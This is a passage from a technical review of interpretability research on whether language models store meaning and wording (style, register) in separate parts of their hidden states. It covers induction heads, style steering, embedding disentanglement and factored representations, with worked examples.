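The geometry of the hidden states also changes near the output. In *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how sharply the path of hidden states turns from one token to the next in Gemma 2 27B. In 600 passages of natural text, the path was straightest in layers 15 to 25 and gradually became less straight toward the final layers. It straightened much less when the researchers shuffled the words. They suspect that the late change comes from preparing for the unembedding, but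 they did not test this. The idea is plausible because successive tokens such as "every", "kid" and "under" have unembedding rows that point in quite different directions, and the final states have to follow them.

Zhang and colleagues describe how the final state could lose information about a sentence. They compare a sentence about a merger, which ends with a chief executive saying that the deal was done, with one about a patient, which ends with a surgeon saying that the procedure was done. Just before the last word, both contexts make "done", "complete" and "successful" likely. The loss pulls both states toward the same few rows, so the states may be close although the sentences are about different things. In the extreme case, all contexts with the same next token would end up with the same final state. *Structure Before Collapse* reports this kind of collapse in small networks. The merger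 example is only an illustration, and Zhang and colleagues report no measured similarity for the two states.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether another internal vector represents sentences better. In an attention layer, each position produces a value vector, which later positions receive when they attend to that position. The researchers averaged these vectors over all tokens and a selected range of layers, then tested the result as a sentence embedding on 14 tasks, without further training.

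| Embedding | Llama 2 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Attention values, selected layers | 52.25 | 51.59 |
| Hidden states, same layers | 33.14 | 32.93 |
| Last layer, weighted average over tokens | 40.46 | 28.03 |
| Last layer, last token only | 33.05 | 23.93 |

Hidden states were better than values only for predicting the next token, where a probe trained on hidden states was 15 to 20 points more accurate.

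Zhang and colleagues conclude that values encode the meaning of a sentence better than hidden states do. It would be a mistake to infer that the hidden states lack that meaning. A value vector is

value = W · normalised hidden state,

where W is a fixed matrix for each layer. Everything in the value vector was already in the hidden state at the same position, and a linear map was enough to extract it. In Qwen3 8B, the value vector has only 1,024 numbers, compared with 4,096 in the hidden state, so the matrix discards most of the dimensions and the score still rises by almost 19 points. The hidden states evidently contained the content, together with other components that got in the way of comparing them. Some of the gain may also come from the normalisation, which the averaged hidden states did not go through.

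Further training supports this reading. After about a million training examples of related texts, averaged hidden states from the last layer of Llama 2 7B scored 61.28 and averaged values scored 62.14. With Qwen3 8B, hidden states scored slightly higher than values. The training leaves little of the original gap, but because it changes the models, these results do not show exactly what the original states contained.

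This is some evidence that content occupies its own part of the hidden state, but it is not conclusive, because many of the tasks reward recognising a topic, and texts on the same topic share vocabulary. A matrix that extracts topic words would do well on these tasks without separating content from wording.

The last token's state also depends on what the next token has to be. In Llama 2 7B, that state scored 33.05 when the text was given alone and 43.55 when the researchers placed the text in a prompt asking for its meaning in one word. The next token then had to sum up the whole sentence, so the sentence's full content became useful for predicting it.

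### Does content come first and wording later?

One result from the trained lenses seems to contradict the idea that the model determines the content first and the wording second. In two models with 32 billion parameters, the lens ranked the final token first in about 20 percent of cases after layer 1. Elsewhere in the same paper, Lombardo and colleagues put the figure at 28 to 33 percent and report that the final token is in the top five about twice as often. The logit lens ranks the final token first in about 1 percent of cases in these early layers. If the exact token is already the leading candidate after one layer, the model might be selecting a wording before it has computed much of the content.

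The other possibility is that these are easy tokens. After "New" the next token is often "York", and after "un" and "h" it may well be "appiness". Predicting these tokens requires no decision about meaning or register. Suppose that a quarter of all tokens are of this kind, and that the lens gets 90 percent of them right but only 5 percent of the rest. Its overall accuracy is then 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.05, or about 26 percent. That is within the range of the reported figures, although the lens would almost never predict correctly whether "child" or "kid" comes next.

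Some of the predictions may also come from the lens itself, as can happen with any probe. After layer 1, the hidden state still clearly identifies the current token, so a map trained on 226 million tokens can learn which token usually follows it, whether or not the model uses that information.

A baseline would help settle the question. One could train the same kind of lens on the token embeddings, before any layer has run, or predict each token from the one or two before it. If either did as well as the layer 1 lens, the early success would not be evidence of commitment. Lombardo and colleagues report an average over all positions, without such a baseline or separate results for different kinds of token.

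A more direct test would look only at cases where content and wording are both open. The four words "child", "kid", "father" and "dad" give two scores at each layer:

content score = logit(child) + logit(kid) − logit(father) − logit(dad)

register score = logit(child) + logit(father) − logit(kid) − logit(dad)

In the earlier example with logits α·m + β·r, the content score is 4α and the register score is 4β, so each depends on only one factor. The clues to both factors should come several sentences before the word, so that a table of common word pairs cannot use them. If the model settles content first, the content score should approach its final value in earlier layers than the register score does. If the model commits to wording early, the order should be reversed. If the early layers only predict easy tokens, both scores should stay near zero in those layers.

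Even an early register score would not prove that the model is committed, because later layers might revise it. An experimenter could test for commitment by patching the final position's state from a casual context into a formal one at an early layer. If the model is already committed at that layer, it should write "kid". The existing interventions suggest that it would not. Haim and McNamee's edits to the final position had little effect before the last third of the network, and in Dumas and colleagues' experiments, moving that state before layer 12 left the answer unchanged. In these tasks, later layers can therefore override whatever the early layers contain about the answer. However, neither experiment tested register or the ordinary text on which the lenses were scored.

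However one explains the lens, the simple sequence from content to wording has another problem: the model sometimes represents constraints on wording before it represents the content. In Dumas and colleagues' translation task, the final position specified the output language before the concept, and nostalgebraist's early guesses in GPT-2 often had the right register before the right word. In these cases, the model still needs the last layers to combine the constraints and the content into a token. The order may depend on the task, since Fierro and colleagues found the reverse in factual recall.

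## Separate carriers for meaning and wording, and how far style separates

Content and constraints on wording, which the last layers combine, could also travel separately within the same layers. Each layer has many attention heads with their own weights, so one head can bring a word's meaning to a position while another brings its exact tokens. Researchers who study copying have found heads of both kinds, but those who study style, register and format have had more trouble telling wording and content apart.

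### Two ways to copy a word

A tokenizer may split the bird name "waxwing" into "w", "ax" and "wing". Suppose the word has appeared once in a text, and "w" has just appeared again. A token induction head, a kind of attention head that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues described in 2021, attends from the new "w" to the earlier "ax" and raises the probability of "ax". The same step then produces "wing". This procedure can copy any string, including nonsense, but it is poorly suited to translation because a word and its translation often have different numbers of tokens.

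*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) describes another kind of head, the concept induction head, which copies a whole word at once. The head attends to the last token of the earlier word, where the model's first layers have built a vector for the whole word, and carries information from that token to the current position.

To find these heads, they wrote prompts that contained some random tokens and a word such as "waxwing", followed by the same random tokens and a single "w". In a second version of each prompt, they replaced everything before the repetition with other random tokens, which left nothing to copy. They then took one head's output at the token just before the final "w", moved it from the first version into the second, and measured

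concept score = P("ax" with the moved output) − P("ax" without it),

averaged over 1,024 words and names. The token "ax" is two places ahead of the patched position. A head that raises its probability has probably carried the whole word, since copying only the next token would have brought just "w". For the token score, they used random tokens in place of the word and measured the change in the probability of the very next one.

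Feucht and colleagues scored every head in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, OLMo 2 7B and Pythia 6.9B as both a concept head and a token head. The two scores did not correlate, and few heads ranked near the top for both. Concept heads clustered in the early-to-middle layers, while token heads were more scattered and more often late. When the tokens did not form a word, the largest effect of any head on the token two places ahead was at most a third as large as when they did. Concept heads therefore seem to carry meaningful units rather than arbitrary runs of tokens.

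The attention patterns mostly agree with the scores. In Llama 2 7B, heads with high token scores tended to attend to the next token (correlation 0.63), and heads with high concept scores tended to attend to the end of the word (0.44). However, one of the strongest token heads also attends to the ends of words.

### What a model loses without each kind of head

Feucht and colleagues then ablated the highest-scoring heads by replacing their outputs with averages over random documents. Their prompts listed ten words and then a parallel list of translations, synonyms, antonyms, capitalised versions or exact copies, which the model had to continue. In Llama 2 7B, removing concept heads lowered accuracy on translations, synonyms and antonyms but left exact copying intact. Removing token heads left the model unable to copy random tokens but still able to translate. The model copied English words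 well after either removal, since either kind of head can copy them.

Llama 3 and OLMo 2 behaved similarly, but removing token heads from Pythia gave less clear results. The pattern was weaker for single-token words, so word length explains part of the difference between the two kinds of head.

Without token heads, a model asked to copy a sentence may paraphrase it instead. After losing 32 of them, Llama 2 7B changed "my comments to his lines" to "my comments on his lines", replaced "in many cases" with "many times", and moved a phrase to the end of the sentence. Llama 3 8B rewrote a Python loop as a list comprehension, a more compact way to build the same list. Feucht and colleagues compare this to deep dyslexia, a disorder in which a patient may read "canary" as "parrot". Like that patient, the model also lost some content when it dropped the words "not without pleasure". The evidence consists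 of examples, and the researchers chose to remove 32 heads because that produced paraphrases without stopping the copying altogether.

These ablations show that some components carry meaning and others carry exact wording. They do not establish a factored representation, in which either can change without the other, because both kinds of head read from and write to the same hidden states. A patching experiment on translation comes closer to establishing one. Feucht and colleagues took the outputs of 80 concept heads at the last token of a Spanish-to-Italian prompt and moved them into a Japanese-to-Chinese prompt. If the Spanish word meant "child", the model wrote the Chinese word for "child". They also moved the outputs of function vector heads, which specify the task a prompt calls for, from a French-to-English prompt into a German-to-Russian one. The model kept the meaning of the German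 word but wrote it in English.

The prompts differ in both content and language, and both interventions act at the last token. In their translation experiments, by contrast, Dumas and colleagues had to patch at the source word to change only the concept. The new result therefore meets the standard for a factored representation, at least for simple concepts and output languages in Llama 2 7B. The two sets of heads overlap, however. In both Llama models, the same head has the highest concept score and the highest function-vector score.

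### The subspaces that the heads read

When an attention head attends to a position with hidden state x, it receives the value vector V · x. A second matrix, O, turns this into an update to the residual stream, so O · V · x is all that the head can carry from that position. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, added up these products for the top 80 concept heads in Llama 2 7B:

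L_concept = Σ O_h · V_h, summed over the 80 heads h.

Multiplying a hidden state by this matrix brings out the information that concept heads read. Summing over token heads instead gives a matrix for wording. Both matrices use the model's own weights, so the method involves no probe that could memorise its labels.

They tested the matrices on word analogies. If the vectors encode the relation between a capital and its country consistently, "Athens" minus "Greece" plus "China" should land closest to "Beijing". With the concept matrix, the closest word was correct 80 percent of the time, compared with 47 percent for raw hidden states.

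Feucht and colleagues suspect that other information in the raw states interferes, and a small calculation shows how it could. Suppose each state is the sum of a meaning vector and a wording vector. The meaning vectors fit the analogy perfectly, and the wording vectors are perpendicular to them and to each other, each with length 1. The analogy arithmetic then produces the meaning of "Beijing" plus leftover wording from the other three words. Its squared distance from the state for "Beijing" is 4, because four wording vectors fail to cancel. Its squared distance from the state for "China" is 2 plus the squared distance between the two meanings, so "China" is closer if the squared distance between the meanings is less than 2. A matrix that removes wording reduces the distance from "Beijing" to zero.

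The token matrix worked better for analogies that depend on spelling, such as "coding" minus "code" plus "dance", which should give "dancing". Noun plurals worked with both matrices, but verb forms such as "searches" worked only with the token matrix, perhaps because that ending marks grammatical agreement and adds little meaning. For verb forms such as "looking", wrong answers were often one of the input words. For comparatives, superlatives and adverbs, neither matrix did better than a sum over all the model's heads.

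These results meet the weakest standard of separation, which is that one readout recovers meaning and another recovers form. They do not show that form has been lost, because both matrices have full rank, which means they discard no direction completely. But accuracy held up when the researchers kept only the 256 strongest of the 4,096 directions, so the useful information occupies a much smaller space.

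The analogies do not show whether the concept and token subspaces are orthogonal. Even two random 256-dimensional subspaces of this space are nearly orthogonal, since projecting a unit vector from one onto the other keeps, on average, only a sixteenth of its squared length. The analogies also do not test register, since none pairs formal words with casual ones.

### Steering style can change the facts

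Style usually runs through a whole passage, so researchers look for it by comparing many texts. In a common method called steering, they average a model's internal vectors over answers written in a given style, subtract the average over ordinary answers, and add the difference to the model's vectors as it writes. If the difference affected only style, the answers would sound different but mean the same.

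*Balancing Stylization and Truth via Disentangled Representation Steering* (Shen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that steering a model toward a style often makes its answers less truthful. Asked which birds can add up numbers as well as humans, a model steered toward Shakespearean English replied, in garbled archaic phrasing, that "fowls of the feathered sort" can. Steering that turns a true answer into a false one changes its content, so it fails the test for a factored representation.

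They looked for the cause in individual attention heads. For each head, they computed a style direction from pairs of answers with the same meaning, and a truth direction from pairs of true and false answers. The two directions overlapped more in heads where probes could detect both properties than in other heads. The reported p-value of 0.0011 is too low for the reported t value of 2.71, but the difference would still pass the usual significance threshold.

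Their method, StyliTruth, keeps the main style directions in these heads as the columns of a matrix S, and removes them from the truth directions by applying

P = I − S · Sᵀ.

It then steers toward the style and truth together, adjusting the strength at each token. Shen and colleagues compared it with other methods on Qwen1.5-14B-Chat, using Shakespearean English and the Chinese style of the novel *Dream of the Red Chamber*. "Style" below is the percentage of answers that a classifier assigned to the target style, and "truth" is the percentage a language model judged both truthful and informative. CAA is the plain steering described above, and DRESS is an earlier method that steers within a style subspace.

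| Method | Chinese: style | Chinese: truth | Shakespeare: style | Shakespeare: truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM Steer | 7.5 | 59.7 | 38.8 | 23.6 |
| CAA | 96.3 | 29.2 | 81.3 | 13.9 |
| DRESS | 98.8 | 30.6 | 97.5 | 33.3 |
| StyliTruth | 91.3 | 50.0 | 97.5 | 38.9 |

Among the methods that changed the style strongly, StyliTruth preserved the most truthfulness. Its Chinese truth score fell from 50.0 to 31.9 when Shen and colleagues left out the separation of subspaces, and to about 20 when they left out the token-by-token adjustment. The separation therefore helps but is not the main reason for the gain.

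It is hard to tell how much of the damage StyliTruth repairs, because the comparison omits the unsteered model. StyliTruth also pushes answers toward truth directly, which could raise its score even if style and truth did not interfere. The truth scores in the table are all multiples of 1/72, which suggests the test had 72 questions. If so, StyliTruth's lead over DRESS in Shakespearean English is four answers. The style and truth subspaces are orthogonal in the shared heads only because the method makes them so.

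### Style directions from repeated sampling

Steering usually starts from a style the researcher has chosen. Mallavarapu and Gu (2026), in *Sampling Reveals Style*, instead looked for styles that a model varies without steering. They sampled 30 responses to one prompt, averaged each response's hidden states in the second-to-last layer, and applied principal component analysis. This finds the direction along which the averages vary most, then the next such direction at right angles to it. They steered the model both ways along each of these two directions and had another language model name the difference in one word, such as "formality".

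To check the labels, the researchers asked people which style controls they would want for each of 20 prompts. In Qwen3.5-4B, 72.8 percent of the discovered labels matched a request. In 75.6 percent of ratings, people also judged that the steered text fit its label. In the early model DeepSeek-7B-Chat, only 35.3 percent of labels matched, because the leading directions mostly reflected structure and syntax. When the same analysis used embeddings of the response texts instead of hidden states, 38.4 percent of labels matched.

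Mallavarapu and Gu call the DeepSeek pattern structural entanglement and suggest that training for strict formatting causes it. Their result does not establish entanglement in the sense used here, because the analysis could miss a style that the model keeps separate. Suppose responses vary along three perpendicular directions, with a variance of 9 for layout, 4 for sentence structure and 1 for formality. An analysis limited to the two directions with the most variance would miss formality, even though the model keeps it entirely separate. Mallavarapu and Gu acknowledge that style may lie in components they did not examine.

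The Qwen result shows that some style can be read from the hidden states and changed by steering. It does not show that style and content are factored, because the raters did not check whether the content stayed the same. It is also not evidence of orthogonal subspaces, since principal component analysis always returns perpendicular directions.

### Splitting an embedding into content and style

Another approach is to train a network to divide a text's vector into a content part and a style part. Wibisono and Wang (2026), in *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments*, do this to learn which changes in wording affect an outcome, such as how many students enrol in a course after reading its description. They first tested two published style embeddings on sentences in which the item (food or drink) and the adjective (positive or negative) varied independently. Probes could tell food from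 drink with 96 and 97 percent accuracy, so the style embeddings still contained content, although it might lie in separate directions from style.

Their own network has four training losses:

- The two parts together must reconstruct the original vector.
- Texts with the same content must have similar content parts.
- Texts with the same style must have similar style parts.
- Any content part should be able to occur with any style part.

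Good reconstruction alone doesn't show that content and style are separated, because the network could copy the whole vector into the content part and leave the style part empty. The losses for matching content and matching style are meant to prevent this. Wibisono and Wang prove that, under suitable assumptions, separation is perfect when the first three losses are zero.

The method succeeded in controlled examples but failed on news headlines when the supervision for style was narrow. A plausible reason is that the losses constrain only the kinds of style that the training examples cover. Results on restaurant reviews were mixed. Wibisono and Wang rewrote a complaint about a terrible Pad Thai in the styles of nine other reviews. The rewrites mostly kept the restaurant and the dish, but in two the Pad Thai became "incredible". That changes the content as defined here, though many researchers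 count sentiment as style.

A test on formality went better. It used SONAR, a sentence embedding with a decoder that turns vectors back into text. Wibisono and Wang simulated an outcome that depended on formality, trained a network to find the feature responsible, and moved the vectors of informal comments in the direction it indicated. In ten steps, average formality rose from about 0.2 to nearly 1 on a 0-to-1 scale. The examples mostly keep their gist, but in one, "umm no stop asking dumb questions!" became "Humpty, no. Stop asking stupid questions."

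This comes close to changing register alone, which must be possible in a factored representation. However, only a few examples suggest that the content survived, and SONAR's vectors represent whole sentences, unlike the hidden states of a next-token model.

### When style and content go together

Wibisono and Wang point out that if all positive reviews were about food and all negative ones about drinks, separating sentiment from subject would be difficult or even impossible. Ordinary text has milder forms of the same problem. Contracts are more formal than text messages but also cover different subjects, so a probe or steering vector for style can pick up content even if the model represents the two separately.

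The words "child", "kid", "father" and "dad" show how this happens. Suppose a model stores each word as m·a + r·b, where a and b are perpendicular unit vectors and m and r are +1 or −1 as before (+1 for a young person and for formal wording). In the earlier example of the school notice and the teenager's diary, 80 percent of formal words refer to a young person and 80 percent of casual words to a parent. The average formal state is then 0.6a + b, and the average casual state is −0.6a − b. The difference between them, which a researcher would use to steer toward formality, is

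1.2a + 2b.

This vector has a cosine of 0.51 with the content direction. Adding it makes the text more formal but also more likely to be about a child. A researcher might conclude that the model entangles register with content, but the mixture comes entirely from the choice of examples. Probe results can mislead in the same way, since a probe that reads only m would identify the register of these words with 80 percent accuracy. If all four words were equally common, the difference would be 2b and that probe would do no better than chance.

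Liu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Style or Content?*, measured how much classifiers rely on such correlations. They define the overlap of content between styles as

α = 1 − I(content; style) / H(style),

where H(style) is the entropy of the style labels and I(content; style) is the number of bits that content reveals about style. At α = 0, content fully determines the style, and at α = 1 it reveals nothing. In the four-word example, content reveals 0.278 of 1 bit, so α is 0.72.

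They used English translations of the Bible, which express the same passages in different styles. To set α, they included some passages in every translation and each of the others in only one. They then trained RoBERTa-large, a model pretrained to predict missing words, to identify which translation a passage came from. The table gives its accuracy in percent with two translations, where guessing scores 50.

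| α in training | Tested at α = 0 | Tested at α = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.9 | 55.3 |
| 0.4 | 84.2 | 75.5 |
| 0.8 | 85.6 | 86.7 |
| 1 | 87.4 | 86.7 |

The classifier that scored highest on test data similar to its training data performed barely above chance when content no longer revealed the style. Training on shared passages somewhat reduced its accuracy on the easy test but taught it a skill that transferred.

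Liu and colleagues also tested whether they could use each classifier's internal vectors to match a passage to the same passage in another translation. This worked more than 70 percent of the time after training at α = 0, but less than 10 percent at α = 1. The α = 1 classifier, which was trained on shared passages, had therefore lost most of the content that this test could detect. This resembles the strongest sense of separation in reverse, with content discarded and style kept, but it resulted from training on style labels rather than from predicting text.

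The study covers one model and one unusual kind of text, and the researchers trained the whole model, whereas a probe leaves the model unchanged. Still, the model and the task stayed the same, and only the overlap varied. A probe trained on hidden states could also rely on content, and a test with the same correlation would not reveal it.

The problem may explain part of the gap between the results for language and those for style. Researchers can pair almost any word with any language, as Feucht and colleagues did in their translation prompts, but they rarely have the same content in several registers. Without such data, they may find entanglement that exists in the examples but not in the model. Mallavarapu and Gu's method has this weakness. If formality and the use of lists vary equally across responses and tend to occur together, the leading component lies halfway between them, at 45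 degrees to each, even if the model stores them separately.

Shen and colleagues avoided much of this by comparing answers with the same meaning, but a correlation in the model's original training text could still matter. Much of the Shakespearean English in that text comes from plays rather than factual writing. If the model has learned that literal truth is less likely in this style, steering toward the style should reduce truthfulness, just as formal wording made "child" more likely in the school notice.

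Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *EDITORS Know Your Style! Editing LoRA Subspaces for Stylistic Attribution and Imitation*, tried to remove the content that correlates with an author's style. They had a language model rewrite each passage as plain statements that keep the facts but not the author's manner, and trained a small set of extra weights for Llama 3.1 8B on these statements. They treated the input directions that these weights relied on most as content directions. They then removed those directions from the inputs to the attention layers while training the model to recognise authors from the original passages.

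On news articles by 50 authors, this raised accuracy from 67.3 percent with ordinary fine-tuning to 80.4 percent. Average gains across seven base models ranged from 3 to 19 percentage points. Two embeddings designed to represent only style scored 8 percent or less on the same articles, which suggests that removing too much content also removes information that helps identify an author.

Wang and colleagues also trained models to write about a given subject in an author's style. When they removed 16 directions per attention module instead of 4, a score for following the requested content rose from 54.7 to 69.5, while resemblance to the author changed little. This is partial evidence for a factored representation, since removing some content directions left style mostly intact. Wang and colleagues assume that style and content are only partly separated. They also lacked texts in which different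 authors express the same content, so they could not directly measure how much of the improvement in recognising authors came from style.

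## Whether training separates independent factors without being asked

When a model appears to mix style with content, the cause may be the choice of texts. Researchers can rule this out by using artificial data. They can generate sequences from several hidden processes, choose how those processes influence one another, and then check whether a trained network represents each process in a separate part of its hidden state.

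Separate and mixed storage can have the same loss, so which one a network learns depends on its small random starting weights, the small steps in which training changes them, and the limited number of dimensions. Separate storage uses fewer dimensions, and gradient descent may also reach it sooner.

### What a predictor has to remember

Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, work out what information a network needs to predict well. They treat text as the output of a process whose state is hidden. Each token makes some states more probable and others less. In the simplest case, the predictive vector is the list of the states' probabilities given the tokens so far. If two contexts have the same predictive vector, each continuation has the same probability after both, so a predictor can ignore any other difference between them.

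Let η be the predictive vector. Let T_x be a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that the process, starting in state i, emits token x and moves to state j. After token x, the vector becomes

η′ = η · T_x / (sum of the entries of η · T_x).

The division makes the probabilities add up to one, so a vector over d states has d − 1 free numbers.

In the four-word example with independent factors, a young person and formal wording each have a probability of 80 percent. A network could store the probabilities of the four combinations, which takes three numbers, since the fourth follows from the others. Shai and colleagues call this a joint representation. The network could instead store 0.8 and 0.8 along two perpendicular directions and multiply them when needed, which is a factored representation in their sense. For factors with d₁, d₂ and so on states, the two need

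joint: d₁ × d₂ × … − 1 dimensions

factored: (d₁ − 1) + (d₂ − 1) + … dimensions.

Separate storage is accurate only if the beliefs stay independent as tokens arrive. Shai and colleagues state the condition, which they call conditional independence, in terms of the matrices: for every token x, T_x must be a product of one matrix per factor. If the hidden factors do not change during the text, this means that

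p(token given content and register) = f(content) × g(register).

Suppose the word "homework" is three times as likely in a text about a young person as in one about a parent, whatever the register. Reading it raises the odds that the text is about a young person from 4:1 to 12:1 and leaves the odds that the text is formal at 4:1. A word may also carry evidence about both factors, as long as the evidence about one does not depend on the other. Shai and colleagues prove that, under this condition, beliefs that start out independent stay independent, and storing them separately loses no information.

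The factors may even influence each other, as long as the influence passes through visible tokens. If a writer becomes more formal after using the word "mortgage", the reader has seen that word too and can update the belief about register separately.

### Five hidden processes in one stream

Shai and colleagues tested the theory with five hidden processes, each with a predictive vector that has two free numbers. At every step, three of the processes each emit one of three symbols, and the other two each emit one of four. Each combination of five symbols has its own token, so there are 3³ × 4² = 432 tokens, plus a separate start marker. The network received only token numbers, with no indication that a token had five parts.

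A joint representation of the five processes varies in 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, and a factored one in 10. Some dimensions of the joint representation matter very little, so the researchers also calculated how many would account for 95 percent of the variance, which was 135 for the joint representation and 10 for the factored one. In a four-layer transformer trained only to predict the next token, the number was 11.

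That network's hidden state had 120 dimensions, too few for the full joint representation, so it might have learned a factored representation because the joint one didn't fit. Shai and colleagues therefore trained networks with up to 480 dimensions, and these also stayed close to the factored prediction. A network trained on a chain of processes, in which earlier outputs affected later processes, stayed close to it too.

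Varying one process's symbols while holding the other four processes fixed showed which dimensions of the hidden state that process used. The five processes used 14 dimensions when measured separately and added up, but 12 when measured together. The totals would match if no two processes shared a direction, so the subspaces are approximately but not exactly orthogonal. Some of the separation was already present in the trained token embeddings, before the first layer. These embeddings varied in about 12 dimensions and grouped the tokens by their hidden symbols. If a language model did the same, the embeddings of "child" and "kid" would differ in the same direction as those of "father" and "dad".

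Recurrent networks, which have no attention layers, gave less clear results. One kind matched the factored prediction when its hidden state had 32 dimensions, but when the hidden state had 64, it used about 16 dimensions for 95 percent of the variance. All the recurrent networks were still closer to the factored prediction than to the joint one.

The count of 11 describes the hidden state after the last layer, so it is weaker evidence about the middle layers than it first appears. When the processes are independent, the log-probability of a token is a sum of five terms, one for each process. Each process with three symbols contributes two log-odds and each with four contributes three, so 12 numbers determine all 432 logits up to a constant. Even a network that mixed the processes in its middle layers would therefore need only about 12 dimensions at the end. The low count is still some evidence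 about the middle layers, because the hidden state is a running sum, and whatever those layers added would remain unless a later layer removed it.

### Content and register under the same condition

Shai and colleagues did not study content or register, so applying their condition to them is an extrapolation. If a text has one of 1,000 contents and one of 10 registers, a joint code needs 1,000 × 10 − 1 = 9,999 dimensions, and a factored code needs 999 + 9 = 1,008. The largest GPT-2 has 1,600 dimensions, so only the factored code would fit. If the text can also be in one of three tenses, the joint code needs 29,999 dimensions and the factored code needs 1,010.

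A model of limited width therefore has a practical reason to separate content from register, even though the loss function has no term that rewards doing so. The pressure is probably weaker than these figures suggest, because a network can store more features than it has dimensions by giving them nearly perpendicular directions, as long as few are active at once. It also doesn't need to track all 10,000 combinations when only a handful are plausible in a given text.

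Whether separate storage is accurate depends on the words. "Kid" suggests both a young person and casual wording, and these two pieces of evidence are more or less independent. "Sick" is different, because it means "ill" in formal text and can mean "excellent" in slang. Suppose, to simplify, that it has only the first meaning in formal text and only the second in slang, that both uses are equally common, and that a reader starts with no idea of the content or the register. The table shows the reader's beliefs about a message that says "His brother is sick".

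| Meaning | Register | Before "sick" | After "sick" | Rebuilt from separate beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ill | formal | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| ill | slang | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| excellent | formal | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| excellent | slang | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

After the word, each meaning still has a probability of one half, and so does each register. A model that stores only these two beliefs has learned nothing from the word, although two of the four combinations are now impossible. The information it loses is the mutual information between meaning and register,

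Σ p(meaning, register) · log₂ [ p(meaning, register) / (p(meaning) · p(register)) ] = 1 bit.

If the next word reveals both the meaning and the register, a model with the joint belief has a loss of 1 bit, and a model with the separate beliefs has a loss of 2 bits. The difference is smaller if the following words depend on only one of the factors, or if the context has already made the register clear. If a model assigns 99 percent probability to the text being formal, storing the beliefs separately adds only 0.08 bits to its loss.

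A model can also handle words like "sick" without a full joint code. One extra coordinate could record whether the meaning and register match in the way "sick" requires, which would increase the total only from 1,008 dimensions to 1,009. The model can also use attention to look back at "sick" once later text has made the register clear. How much content and register need to mix therefore depends on how many words behave like "sick" and how often the register is still uncertain when they occur.

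### What networks do when factoring costs accuracy

Shai and colleagues created a milder conflict between separate storage and accurate prediction by replacing some tokens with random ones. Each genuine token is evidence about all five processes, but the network cannot distinguish genuine tokens from random ones, which are evidence about none. The beliefs about the processes therefore become correlated.

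In a small example, "child", "kid", "father" and "dad" are equally likely, and a random choice among the four replaces half of all words. After "child", the combination of a young person and formal register has a probability of 0.625, and the other three combinations have 0.125 each. If the two factors are stored separately, "young person" and "formal" each have a probability of 0.75, and multiplying them gives 0.5625 instead of 0.625. If the following text reveals both factors, this error adds about 0.07 bits to the average prediction loss, far less than the full bit that can be lost with "sick".

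The researchers tried eight noise levels, replacing from none to half of the tokens. At every level, the hidden states shrank to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps. With up to 5 percent noise, they stayed near 10. With more noise, they slowly expanded as training continued, and the loss fell further. Even with half the tokens replaced, the final spread of variance was closer to the factored prediction than to the joint one.

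Shai and colleagues conclude that transformers have an inductive bias toward factoring, even where it makes predictions worse. The final loss alone can't explain the early factored phase, because the same networks later found more accurate solutions that used more dimensions. But a bias toward factoring may not be necessary either. A network would pass through the same phase if it learned the largest effects in the data first, because the correlations between processes are small.

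### The order in which gradient descent learns

In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) offer a theoretical reason why gradient descent might give each concept its own direction. They model text using hidden concepts that govern the next token, and show that the next-token loss and gradient descent together promote linear representations of those concepts. They found such representations in networks trained on simulated data of this kind, and confirmed some of the theory's predictions in Llama 2.

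Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, describe which directions emerge and in what order. They build a matrix with a row for each word and a column for each context. An entry is 1 if the word follows that context anywhere in the training text and 0 otherwise. They then subtract each column's average and use a singular value decomposition to split the matrix into perpendicular patterns of different strengths. According to their theory, the word and context vectors become combinations of these patterns, and the model learns the strongest patterns first.

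In this example, the rows of the matrix are "child", "kid", "father" and "dad", in that order. A context that requires a formal word but leaves the person open has the column (1, 0, 1, 0). Subtracting the average gives (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5), which is a pure register pattern. A context that settles the person but leaves the register open gives (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5) after the same subtraction, which is a pure content pattern. If eight contexts settle only the register and two settle only the person, the register pattern has strength √8 (about 2.8) and the content pattern has strength √2 (about 1.4). The model would then learn register first and content second, on perpendicular axes. If the two strengths were equal, the matrix would not determine the axes, and the model could learn any rotation of them.

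In an artificial dataset about organisms, the strongest pattern separated plants from animals, and the next separated mammals from other animals. However, Zhao and Thrampoulidis note that some patterns have no meaning recognisable to people. Their theory also assumes that training can set every context's vector freely, without constraints from an architecture. The argument about learning order relies on a squared-error loss and a known result about two-layer networks. It makes the early factoring in the noise experiment less surprising, but it does not prove that transformers must behave this way.

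### Early structure that fades

The picture changes if every context allows only one word. With four such contexts, one for each word, the matrix contains three patterns of equal strength: content, register and the product of the two. No pattern comes first, and the output words give the model no reason to favour content and register over their product. Written in these three coordinates, the words are

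- child = (1, 1, 1)
- kid = (1, −1, −1)
- father = (−1, 1, −1)
- dad = (−1, −1, 1).

These are the corners of a regular tetrahedron, so "child" is as far from "kid" as it is from "dad". A linear probe can still read register from the second coordinate, but the step from "child" to "kid" now differs from the step from "father" to "dad". Flipping only the second coordinate of "child" gives a point equally similar to "child", "kid" and "dad". The arrangement therefore meets the weakest test of separation but is not a factored representation.

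Researchers first found this arrangement, called neural collapse, in image classifiers after long training. Examples with the same label had converged on one vector, and the vectors for different labels were all equally far apart. Long stretches of text hardly ever repeat, so nearly every long context in a language model's training data has exactly one next token. The theory seems to predict that language models will collapse too.

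*Structure Before Collapse* tested this with three artificial languages. In the simplest one, an input such as "768, dark red, small circle" has the answer "red circle". The number is different in every example, so no input repeats. The 800 examples had eight possible answers, one for each combination of two colours and four shapes. The researchers compared the last hidden states of every pair of inputs to see whether their similarity depended on how many attributes the inputs shared or only on whether they had the same answer.

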